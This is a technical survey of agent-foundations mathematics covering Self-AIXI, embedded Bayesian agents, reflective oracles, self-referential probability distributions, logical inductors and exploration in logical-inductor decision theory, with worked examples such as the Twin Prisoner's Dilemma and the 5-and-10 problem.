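AIXI considers all its possible future actions whenever it chooses one. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Elliot Catt and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler agent, Self-AIXI, which has a mixture ζ over the policies it might be following as well as a mixture ξ over environments. It takes the action that would be best now if ζ chose all its later ones. As ζ learns from the agent's behaviour, it comes to predict that the agent will keep improving on its predicted policy in this way. Some practical systems similarly train a policy to predict the results of a computationally intensive search.

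ζ can learn the agent's behaviour only if the class of policies includes Self-AIXI's own. Catt and colleagues assumed this but gave no example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class. A program with the oracle can approximate the values that Self-AIXI compares, and the oracle can then compare them, as it does for best responses.

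This does not yet prove that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI. The proof by Catt and colleagues also requires a condition on how well the agent predicts the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and nobody has shown that any pair of policy and environment classes meets it.

### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI learns about policies only from its actions, and about environments only from its percepts. Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues remove this separation in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their *embedded Bayesian agents* have a prior over "universes", each of which describes an agent's actions and percepts together. An agent's own action is therefore evidence about the rest of the universe, including any agents that resemble it.

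The difference matters in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. With the payoffs in the table above, suppose an evidential agent gives probability ½ to a universe where both players cooperate and ½ to one where both defect. It expects 2 if it cooperates, since it would then learn that it is in the first universe, and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. If the agent has the same beliefs about each player but treats their actions as independent, the copy cooperates with probability ½ whatever the agent does. The agent then expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it defects.

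Meulemans and colleagues measure this kind of link by comparing the probability of a universe with the product of the probabilities of its two parts, the agent's policy and its environment. In the example, the ratio is ½ to ¼, or 1 bit. They prove that a prior favouring universes with short descriptions always links agents to their environments to some degree, because describing similar agents together takes fewer bits than describing them separately.

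The link between two agents' choices can be too weak to produce cooperation. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to its opponent being a copy and otherwise treats the opponent's choice as independent of its own. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against an independent opponent, whatever that opponent does, and 1 less against a copy. If the agent's choice doesn't change q, cooperating is better only when q is above ½.

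Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium here, because Nash equilibrium assumes the opponent's strategy stays fixed when a player changes its own. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions relate to those of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each policy is a best response given the true similarities between the agents. With a grain of truth, embedded Bayesian agents in repeated games converge to ε-versions of the subjective equilibrium, and under further conditions to ε-versions of the embedded equilibrium. The subjective equilibrium is easier to reach because agents do not have to be right about the results of actions they never take.

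These agents have a grain of truth only if their hypotheses include universes containing agents that use the same predictor. A reflective oracle makes this possible. Meulemans and colleagues also introduce an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, and prove that one exists. Its hypotheses are programs that may use the inductor.

Their summary of results does not give the inductor's level in the arithmetical hierarchy, and an existence theorem alone does not establish one. Putnam's argument gives a lower bound. The hypotheses include every computable universe, so the inductor learns every computable sequence, and no program can approximate such a predictor to a stated precision. The version that uses a reflective oracle also has an upper bound, because its predictions are limit-computable if the oracle is.

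### Choosing one step at a time

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) studies a related agent called *self-reflective AIXI*. The agent uses a reflective oracle to predict its own actions and percepts with a single mixture. At each step, it takes the action after which it expects the most reward, and it predicts its later actions instead of planning them. Ordinary Solomonoff induction may fail for such an agent because the agent's own actions are not lower semicomputable and so fall outside the hypothesis class. With the oracle, the class includes them.

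An agent that predicts its later actions can learn that it will not always control them. Wyeth considers a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it misbehaves there and stay away.

But the same doubt about its own future can hold the agent back when nothing is wrong. In the "sink or swim" example, the agent is on one island and wants to reach another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. The agent jumps only if it predicts with probability above 0.5 that it would then swim. If it starts out less confident, it stays on the island and never finds out whether it would have swum. AIXI would jump because it assumes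 that it can carry out its plan. The condition in Catt and colleagues' proof can also fail in this way.

Wyeth tried to prove that enough self-trust prevents this. Under the proposed theorem, an agent's policy in a deterministic environment is ε-optimal if the agent gives probability at least 1 − δ to the combination of that environment and its own actual policy, for small enough δ. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take. Wyeth also doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

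Wyeth also finds surprisingly little difference between an agent with one joint mixture and an agent with separate mixtures for its policy and environment. If all the mixtures use the same oracle, each arrangement gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. This is because an oracle program can combine the separate mixtures into a joint hypothesis, or split the joint mixture into a policy and an environment. A fixed factor matters little to an agent's predictions over a long history, but it can still determine the outcome of a one-round game such as the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

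### Five dollars or ten

Agents that search for proofs can take 5 dollars instead of 10 because of a spurious counterfactual, and an evidential agent with a reflective oracle can make a similar mistake. Suppose 5 dollars has value ½ and 10 dollars has value 1. The value of taking the 10 is estimated by a program E, which simulates the agent repeatedly until the simulated agent takes the 10, then outputs 1. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above ¾, and takes the 10 if the answer is yes and the 5 if it is no.

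Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes. If a is positive, one of the simulated agents eventually takes the 10, so E outputs 1 with certainty and the oracle must always answer yes. If a is 0, the agent never takes the 10, E runs forever, and the oracle may always answer no. The definition of a reflective oracle therefore permits both an agent that always takes the 10 and one that always takes the 5.

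Jessica Taylor observes in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (EDT is evidential decision theory) that the bad solution is extremely unstable. If the agent takes the 10 with any probability δ > 0, its estimates become correct, because the expected value given that it takes the 10 is 10δ/δ = 10 dollars. At δ = 0 this becomes 0/0, so the estimate can be anything. Taylor uses this instability and a relative of the reflective oracle, called a *reflective conditional oracle distribution*, to design a variant of the agent that always takes the 10.

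Self-reflective AIXI avoids division by zero in another way, because its mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. Even if the agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of what it will do, it can still condition on doing something else. But its estimate for that other action depends on hypotheses under which the agent would take it, and those hypotheses may be wrong about everything else. Wyeth leaves open what happens as the probabilities of such actions approach zero.

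### Must everyone use the same oracle?

All of these results about games assume that the players share one reflective oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. For example, two drivers approaching each other pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle may have both drivers keep left, and another may have both keep right. The drivers pass safely if they share an oracle, but if each consults a different one, they can crash even though each oracle is right about all programs that use it. A shared oracle therefore selects an equilibrium for the players, who would otherwise need conventions or communication to settle on one.

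Agents that use different oracles can also lose the grain of truth, because a strategy that is computable with one oracle may not be computable with another. This problem does not arise when an ordinary program can approximate the opponents' strategies to a stated precision.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that assuming a shared oracle is reasonable for an agent that predicts itself, since it can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. The environment need not use the oracle, as long as the agent's hypotheses include that environment. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, might be modelled as sharing an oracle. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents reasoning about others of similar or lower intelligence. But similar intelligence does not guarantee agreement, since two equally intelligent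 drivers can disagree about which side of the road to drive on.

Limit computability partly solves the problem of sharing an oracle, because two agents can agree on one finite program, such as the search that Leike and colleagues describe, and their guesses will converge to the same oracle. Until they converge, the agent that has searched further may be using different answers from the other.

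## Probabilities for logical sentences that include claims about themselves

A reflective oracle answers questions about the outputs of programs. An agent may also need probabilities for other mathematical sentences, such as "program e halts on every input", and for sentences about its own probabilities. Assigning these is difficult in ordinary probability theory, which treats every logical consequence as already known. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

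### Coherent probabilities are uncomputable

Let P give a number to every sentence of a formal language, and the same number to logically equivalent sentences. P is *coherent* if it gives tautologies 1 and contradictions 0, and if

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ)

for all sentences φ and ψ. It is coherent over a theory T if it also gives every theorem of T probability 1. The *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains what these rules amount to. Suppose we go through all sentences in order and add either the sentence or its negation to a growing theory, with the probabilities that P gives them conditional on what we have added so far. The finished theory then contains φ with probability P(φ).

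No program can approximate to a stated precision a P that is coherent over Peano arithmetic (PA). If one could, it would solve the consistent guessing problem, which no program can solve. For any program e, we would approximate P("e returns true") to within ¼ and guess "true" if the estimate was above ½. If e returns true, PA proves this by tracing the computation, so the estimate is at least ¾. If e returns false, PA refutes the sentence, so the estimate is at most ¼. The guesses would be right about every program that returns an answer. Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat give essentially this argument in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*.

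A program with a halting oracle can easily assign coherent probabilities to logical sentences. It goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one that, according to the oracle, is consistent with PA and the sentences accepted so far. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get probability 0. This assignment is limit-computable by the limit lemma, but the procedure doesn't ensure that sentences about the assignment itself get accurate probabilities.

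### The reflection principle

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express a liar sentence, which is true exactly when it is not true. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability in a 2013 draft paper that grew out of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

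They add a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences can mention probabilities. One might then require, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, that

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

No coherent P meets this requirement. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". Then P(G) is below 1 exactly when P is certain that it is, which means exactly when P(G) = 1. The *reflection principle* keeps only one direction:

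if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Now let G be equivalent to "P(G) < ½". If P(G) were below ½, P would assign probability 1 to "P(G) < ½", so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above ½, P would assign probability 1 to "P(G) > ½", which implies that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly ½. This causes no contradiction, because every open interval that contains ½ also contains numbers on both sides of it. P assigns probability 1 to the claims that P(G) is between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on, but it assigns probability ½ to the claim that P(G) is below ½, which is G itself.

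For each particular n, P therefore assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is not below ½ − 1/n. Yet it assigns probability ½ to the claim that P(G) is below ½ − 1/n for *some* n. Both can hold only if P assigns positive probability to *non-standard* models of arithmetic, which satisfy the axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* states more generally that every coherent P satisfying the reflection principle assigns probability 1 to non-standard models.

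The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's theorem, like the proof for reflective oracles. For each coherent assignment P′, consider the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b" about P′. At least one always exists, because the symbol P can be interpreted in any way. We can take a model of T, interpret the symbol as P′, and give each sentence 1 or 0 according to whether it holds in the model. Kakutani's theorem then yields an assignment that gives probability 1 to every true interval statement about itself. The theorem requires these probabilities of 1 to carry over to limits, and they do because the intervals are open. If a sequence of assignments converges to P′, and P′(φ) is strictly between a and b, then from some point on every assignment in the sequence also gives φ a value strictly between a and b.

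If P is coherent over T and satisfies the reflection principle, it must give probability 0 to R, the general statement that it does both. The first G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1". The reflection principle makes P(G) equal to 1, since any lower value would make P give G probability 1. The same reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves that R implies P(G) = 1, and therefore that if R is true, G is false. But P gives "G is false" probability 0, so it must give R probability 0 as well.

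Fallenstein proposed a weaker principle, which requires P to be right only about the averages of quantities. P may then overestimate its own probabilities in some models if it underestimates them in others. Some assignments satisfy this principle and also assign probability 1 to the statement that they satisfy it.

### A distribution that is right about its own definition

In the 2013 paper, P is a symbol for probabilities that the language does not define. Christiano asked whether a formula could define a distribution that satisfies the reflection principle for that same formula. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat constructed such a distribution, Q, which a program with a halting oracle can compute to any stated precision. The definition of Q can refer to Q for the same reason that a program can use its own number.

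The earlier existence proof relied on the symbol being open to any interpretation, but T may prove facts about Q. If T proved that Q(φ) = 0.5, no distribution coherent over T could assign probability 1 to Q(φ) being between 0.2 and 0.4. For a P′ with P′(φ) = 0.3, no assignment of the kind that Kakutani's theorem requires would then exist.

Q therefore begins with a step that resembles the chicken rule. It lists all finite descriptions of how it might behave, such as "Q(φ) is between 0.2 and 0.4, and Q(ψ) is between 0.7 and 0.8", and uses the halting oracle to check whether T refutes any of them. If so, Q finds the first refutation and outputs values that fit the refuted description.

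As with the chicken rule, a sound T contains no such refutation. Consistency is enough to rule one out. If T refuted a description, it could also prove that Q finds this refutation first and therefore behaves as described, which would make T inconsistent.

So T is consistent with every finite description of Q. It is also consistent with every complete description, because a contradiction would use only finitely many statements. The fixed-point argument therefore works again, and it shows that there is a coherent distribution F that gives "a < Q(φ) < b" probability 1 whenever a < F(φ) < b. If Q outputs the values of such an F, then Q gives probability 1 to every true statement of this form about its own values.

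The second step finds these values. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat first describe a version that picks the least fixed point in a certain ordering, which requires set theory and far more than a halting oracle. They then replace it with a version that a program can compute using the halting oracle. They turn the conditions on F into axioms about a new symbol f. These axioms are consistent because a suitable F exists. The program completes the axioms as before, accepting each sentence that is consistent with them and with the sentences accepted so far. To find Q(φ) to within 0.001, it looks for accepted sentences that place f(φ) in a short enough interval.

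The completed theory may describe a value f(φ) that differs from an ordinary number by an infinitesimal amount. Ever shorter intervals containing f(φ) still identify that ordinary number, which becomes Q(φ). The reflection principle still holds after this rounding because its intervals are open. If Q(φ) is strictly between a and b, so is f(φ), and the axioms then make Q certain of "a < Q(φ) < b".

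By the limit lemma, an ordinary program can compute approximations that converge to each value of Q. No coherent distribution over PA is computable, so Q is about as low in the arithmetical hierarchy as such a distribution can be.

### What the hiding step costs

T can prove very little about Q. For example, it cannot prove that Q gives "1 + 1 = 2" a probability other than 0.3, although Q assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability is above 0.99. Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat regard this as a serious loss, because the main attraction of a definable distribution was that an agent could use its theory to reason about it. They call their method "technical and not fundamental".

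A commenter replied that what T can prove matters little, as long as the distribution does not assign probability 1 to falsehoods about itself, because one could update it on reports of its own values. Q fails this condition because, by the argument about R, it assigns probability 0 to the true statement that it is coherent and reflective. If T is strong enough to prove that its own consistency would make Q coherent and reflective, then Q also assigns probability 0 to "T is consistent", even though for each n it assigns probability 1 to the statement that no proof of a contradiction in T has length n.

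### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Q needs a halting oracle to report even an approximate value. Garrabrant and colleagues instead study probabilities that a program can compute exactly each day, but that become coherent only in the limit. Their *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of assignments P₁, P₂, P₃, …, where Pₙ(φ) is the probability of φ on day n. Meanwhile, another program lists the theorems of T. For example, by day n it might have listed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

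Pₙ(φ) can be read as the price in dollars of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. A *trader* is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices so far, so a tiny change in a price changes those amounts only slightly.

A *world* is a way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems listed so far true. The trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its holdings if that world's labels are correct. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worths, over all days and all the worlds still possible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader exploits it.

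For example, suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, these shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. If the prices stay the same, the trader can keep buying and exploit the market, even though neither φ nor ψ is ever listed.

### How to set the prices

A sentence can refer to its own price. Suppose χ is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy χ at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, the trader would profit whatever the price was. The continuity requirement rules this trader out, because a trader whose trades vary continuously with price, buying at low prices and selling at high ones, must do neither at some price in between.

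Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm has three parts. The first sets prices against a single trader whose strategy is known in advance. If a rule raises the price of every sentence the trader buys and lowers the price of every sentence it sells, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit in any world. A program can search lists of fractions for prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which limits its total gain to $1.

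The second part gives a trader a budget of b dollars and scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than b in any world still possible. The third combines all traders k = 1, 2, 3, … with all budgets b = 1, 2, 3, … into one firm, with weights 2^(−k−b), and lets trader k start on day k. If some trader could exploit the market, it could do so within some budget, and the firm would receive a fixed fraction of its profits. All the other members together could lose at most

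Σ 2^(−k−b) b = 2 dollars,

so the firm would exploit the market too. But the algorithm sets each day's prices against the firm, so neither the firm nor any trader can exploit it.

A program can find the fixed point that an inductor needs each day because that point only has to be approximate and cover finitely many sentences. A reflective oracle, by contrast, is an exact fixed point for infinitely many queries at once.

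### Convergence and coherence

The probability of every sentence converges. If the price of φ instead fell below p − ε and rose above p + ε infinitely often, a trader could buy one share whenever the price was low and sell it whenever the price was high, making at least 2ε each time. It would never hold more than one share, so it could make unbounded profits with bounded risk. The full proof uses a continuous version of this trader. Similar arguments show that the limit P∞ is coherent over T. P∞ is therefore limit-computable but not computable.

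If T does not refute φ, P∞(φ) is above 0. If it were 0, a trader could buy one share of φ at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. The shares would cost at most $1 in total, but their value would grow without bound in worlds where φ is true. Similarly, P∞(φ) is below 1 if T does not prove φ.

No program can compute how long to wait for a theorem's probability to come close to 1. Suppose a program could compute, for every φ and every ε, a day after which Pₙ(φ) stays above 1 − ε if T proves φ. We could then decide whether T proves φ by searching in parallel for a proof and for an ε and a day after the computed one on which Pₙ(φ) is 1 − ε or less. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the limit is below 1 if there is no proof. But no program can decide which sentences T proves.

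Not every reasoner that learns from proofs converges, because someone who chooses which theorems to reveal may be able to drive its probabilities up and down forever. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior by Eisenstat that prevents this. The prior's probabilities change by a form of Bayesian updating and converge to a coherent distribution.

### Learning before the proofs arrive

Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee by itself, because an inductor could still give absurd probabilities until the relevant proofs appeared. The criterion also requires the inductor to learn patterns. If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) tends to 1, however long the proofs are. For example, if a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor learns to give high probability, by day n, to the program outputting one of these on input n,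 perhaps long before anyone could run it on that input.

Its probabilities are also calibrated in the following sense on any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ that T can decide. Suppose the days on which Pₙ(φₙ) is between 0.79 and 0.81 have infinite total weight, with days near the edges of this range counting only partly. If the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to a number in that range. If it does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range infinitely often.

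In the second case, a reasoner can look very poorly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where each group has its own distant digit of π and all its sentences are true exactly when that digit is even. A reasoner who cannot compute these digits should give each sentence probability ½. But each group is much larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the share of true sentences so far rises well above ½ after a large true group and falls well below it if the next group is false.

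The inductor's beliefs about its own probabilities also become accurate. Unlike with Q, T can prove the exact value of any Pₙ(φ) by tracing the computation, so no step needs to hide the inductor from T. The inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Let f(n) be a later day that is easy to compute. The difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and the probability that the inductor expects to give φₙ on day f(n) tends to 0. So it does not keep predicting that its opinion will rise. The self-trust theorem adds that, up to an error that tends to 0,

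Eₙ[1(φₙ) · w] ≥ p · Eₙ[w].

Here Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The weight w is 1 if the inductor's probability for φₙ on day f(n) is clearly above p, between 0 and 1 if it is only slightly above p, and 0 if it is not above p. Roughly, conditional on its later probability for φₙ being above 95%, the inductor's current probability for φₙ is at least about 95%.

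This would be false with a sharp threshold. Let φₙ be the claim that the inductor will give φₙ a probability below ½ on day f(n). If the inductor supposes that this probability will be at least ½, it should conclude that φₙ is false, whatever it will believe on that day. The gradual weight allows for this exception.

### A program that predicts itself and does the opposite

Let A be a program that chooses action 1 or 0 every day. On day n, it computes the inductor's probability Pₙ("A takes action 1 on day n"). It takes action 1 if this probability is below ½ and action 0 otherwise. A always halts because the inductor's probabilities are computable.

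These probabilities tend to ½. If they were above ½ + ε on infinitely many days, A would take action 0 on each of those days, so the sentence would be false. A trader could sell one share for more than 50 cents, wait until T refuted the sentence, and repeat. It would risk less than 50 cents at a time and its profits would grow without limit, so it would exploit the market. If the probabilities were below ½ − ε infinitely often, a trader could buy shares in the same way.

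A's actions never settle. If A took action 1 every day from some point on, the sentences "A takes action 1 on day n" would from then on form a sequence of theorems that is easy to write down, and their probabilities would tend to 1. If A settled on action 0, the probabilities would tend to 0. The proportion of days on which A takes action 1 comes arbitrarily close to ½ infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to ½. The same is true on any infinite set of days that an efficient program can pick out, such as the even-numbered days. A may still repeat a single action for very long runs.

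A deterministic program can therefore use self-prediction in place of a coin toss. If we replace the threshold ½ with 0.8 and the proportion of days with action 1 converges, it converges to 0.8. The actions are random only relative to the inductor, since a program with enough time to compute Pₙ can predict every action exactly.

Before logical inductors, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proposed this behaviour as a test for predictors. In one version, a program runs a randomising predictor on the program's own text and outputs the opposite bit. If the predictor outputs 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. A separate run of the predictor is then right with probability

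q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

This is 0.18 at q = 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at q = ½. So ½ is the best the predictor can do, and the post requires the predictor's probabilities to converge to ½.

Three quantities in the example with A behave differently:

| Quantity | As the days pass |
|---|---|
| Probability that A takes action 1 on one fixed day, such as day 7 | Tends to 0 or 1, whichever is correct |
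| Probability on day n that A takes action 1 that day | Tends to ½ |
| A's action on day n | Keeps switching forever |

The convergence theorem covers only the first row. The second follows because T decides each day's sentence, so traders eventually collect their winnings.

An agent that keeps revising a single choice may not get this feedback. Suppose the agent's choice on day n is action 1 if Pₙ(S) is below ½ and action 0 otherwise, where S is the sentence "the agent eventually settles on action 1". By the theorem, Pₙ(S) converges. If the limit is below ½, the agent settles on action 1 and S is true. If the limit is above ½, it settles on action 0 and S is false. Either way, the inductor ends up favouring the wrong answer. If the limit is exactly ½, the probabilities may keep crossing ½, and the agent may never settle even though its beliefs converge.

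The argument that gave ½ for A does not apply here. If T proved S, the probability would tend to 1 and S would be false. If T refuted S, the probability would tend to 0 and S would be true. A sound T therefore neither proves nor refutes S, and no trader is ever certain to profit from a bet on S alone.

### Which truths must the limit disbelieve?

Some programs never halt although T cannot prove it. The inductor's probability that such a program never halts converges to a number below 1. The simple guesser that outputs "never halts" until the program halts does better, because it is eventually right about every program. One might therefore require a computable sequence of probabilities to converge to 1 on every true Π⁰₁ sentence, meaning every true sentence of the form "for all n, this checkable fact about n holds".

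Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in July 2013 that this requirement, together with some plausible coherence conditions, leads to arbitrarily low limiting probabilities for some short true Π⁰₂ sentences (summarised in MIRI's *New report*, 2014). "Program p halts on every input" is a Π⁰₂ sentence.

A diagonal argument shows why. Suppose the probabilities Pₙ are computable, converge for every sentence, and tend to 1 on every true Π⁰₁ sentence. Suppose also that if the probability of a sentence tends to 1, the probability of any sentence that contradicts it tends to 0. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program p that refers to the sentence H, "p halts on every input". On input n, p looks for a day m ≥ n on which Pₘ(H) is below 0.01, and halts if it finds one.

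If H were false, p would run forever on some input k. Then "p never halts on k" would be a true Π⁰₁ sentence, so its probability would tend to 1 and the probability of H would tend to 0. But then p would find a suitable day on every input and always halt, which contradicts the assumption that H is false. So H is true, which means that Pₘ(H) is below 0.01 on infinitely many days and its limit is at most 0.01. Replacing 0.01 with a much smaller number makes p only slightly longer.

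The argument assumes very little coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the requirement cannot be met with full coherence. If it were met, the limiting probabilities would be close to 1 whenever a program with a halting oracle returned true, and close to 0 whenever it returned false. A program with a halting oracle could then solve the consistent guessing problem for all such programs, which the usual diagonal argument rules out.

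Every limit-computable distribution that is coherent over PA therefore gives some true Π⁰₁ sentence a probability below 1. Q can even give "T is consistent" probability 0. An inductor over PA gives "PA is consistent" a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. It does better on halting questions with a time limit. If a program never halts, then for any computable function f, the inductor's probability on day n that the program halts within f(n) steps tends to 0, even if T cannot prove that the program never halts.

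## Decision rules that learn from their own repeated choices

A logical inductor gives an agent computable probabilities for statements about its own actions and their results. An agent that faces the same kind of problem every day can use these probabilities, without an oracle, to estimate the utility of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. But it gets feedback only on the actions it takes, so it can settle on a worse action and never find out.

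### How an agent learns to take the 5

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that takes either 5 or 10 each day and receives a tenth of that number as its utility. On day n, it takes the 5 if

Eₙ[U | it takes the 5] > Eₙ[U | it takes the 10],

and otherwise it takes the 10. Eₙ is again the inductor's expected value on day n. With some logical inductors, this agent takes the 5 every day.

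The estimates come from conditional contracts. One contract pays U if the agent takes the 10 and refunds the buyer if the agent takes the 5. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and uses it to hold the estimate for the 5 at about 0.5 and the estimate for the 10 at about 0. The agent then takes the 5 and receives 0.5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate and its bets about the 10 are refunded, so it has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. A rival trader that buys the contract on the 10 for almost nothing only gets its money back. Nobody can make unlimited profits from the false estimate, so the market still satisfies the criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues.

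This agent immediately settles on the wrong action. The example assumes that the inductor learns each day's action and utility by the next day. If this takes longer, the trader can use the same strategy on days that are far enough apart.

The estimate of 0 is a spurious counterfactual, like those that arise in proof search. Sam Eisenstat, commenting on Garrabrant's post, pointed out that ideas from proof search would solve this example. An inductor that gave probability 1 to everything already proved, and always kept its probabilities consistent with "and", "or" and "not", would estimate that taking the 10 yields 1. But the example stands for problems in which the agent cannot prove the results of its actions and has to generalise from experience. Another commenter suggested making the market assign every action a probability of at least ε. Eisenstat replied that this would not help, because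 the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the 10.

### Forcing the agent to explore

The usual remedy is *ε-exploration*, which makes the agent try every action from time to time. Garrabrant's version uses the inductor's predictions instead of a coin:

1. If Pₙ("the agent takes the 5") is below ε, take the 5.
2. If Pₙ("the agent takes the 10") is below ε, take the 10.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher estimate.

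The first two steps are a probabilistic relative of the chicken rule. If the agent took the 10 only finitely often, the inductor's probability that it takes the 10 would tend to 0, and step 2 would then make it take the 10. So it takes the 10 infinitely often. Each time, the trader that sold contracts on the 10 for almost nothing has to pay out 1 on each of them. It eventually runs out of money, and the estimate for the 10 rises. (Taylor's conditional oracles rely on the same fact, that any positive probability of taking the 10 corrects its estimate.)

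From then on, the agent takes the 5 only because of step 1. If the share of days on which it takes the 5 converges, the limit is at most ε. At ε = 0.01, the numbers it takes then average at least 9.95 in the long run. Its choices never settle, because it keeps going back to the 5.

Exploration is harmless here because taking the worse action loses little. An agent that makes thousands of decisions, some of which include a disastrous option, cannot safely take every option one time in a hundred.

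### Exploring less and less

One option is to shrink the exploration rate over time. *Density Zero Exploration*, which credits its idea to Garrabrant, requires the rate to tend to 0, so that the agent loses little in the long run. The total amount of exploration must still be infinite, so that no trader can afford to misprice an action forever.

A rate of 2⁻ⁿ on day n is too low, because the rates add up to only 1. With a rate of 1/n, the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, but a wealthy trader can choose to interfere only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the rates are ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and again add up to 1. The agent may then choose badly on all these days, which matters if they are the important ones.

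If the agent explores by self-prediction, traders can even prevent it from exploring on these days. On day 2ᵏ, a second trader keeps the probability that the agent takes the 10 slightly above 2⁻ᵏ, so step 2 never applies. The shares it buys turn out to be worthless, but together they cost only about a dollar. The same method works against any quickly computable rate that tends to 0, because traders can pick days so far apart that the rates on them have a finite sum.

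The repair is to explore infinitely often on every set of days that an efficient program can pick out. Give each such set X a positive weight p(X), with weights that add up to 1. On day n, the agent explores with probability

εₙ = Σ p(X)/k,

where the sum runs over the sets X that contain n, and n is the k-th day in X. Over the days in X, the rates add up to at least p(X)(1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), which is infinite, so no trader can misprice an action on all of them without running out of money. Traders cannot use any other sets, because their strategies must be efficiently computable. The rate εₙ still tends to 0. Each term shrinks as n grows, since k grows with it, and no term ever exceeds p(X).

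The total is infinite, but it can grow very slowly. If X has weight 0.01, its own term guarantees an expected total of one exploratory action only after about 10⁴³ days in X.

Slow feedback also complicates the proof that the agent explores infinitely often. The proof would use a trader that profits by selling shares in "the agent explores today" if exploration stops. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* notes that if the results arrive very late, this trader may build up unlimited debts while it waits. An update to the post says the problem disappears if the results arrive promptly on some suitable subset of the days.

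With this repair, an agent whose actions have only short-term effects behaves optimally in the limit. Its choices don't settle, because it takes every action infinitely often, but the share of exploratory actions tends to 0. No such exploration schedule is safe if one of the actions permanently destroys everything of value, because the agent will eventually take that action.

### A predictor no stronger than the agent

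Exploration gives the agent accurate estimates of what happens when it explores, and these can differ from what happens when it takes the same action as a habit. Garrabrant demonstrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem. On day n, the agent receives the number it takes plus

100 × Pₙ("the agent takes the 5").

(Garrabrant divides the total by 1,000 to keep utilities between 0 and 1.) The predictor is the agent's own inductor, so it has exactly the same information as the agent.

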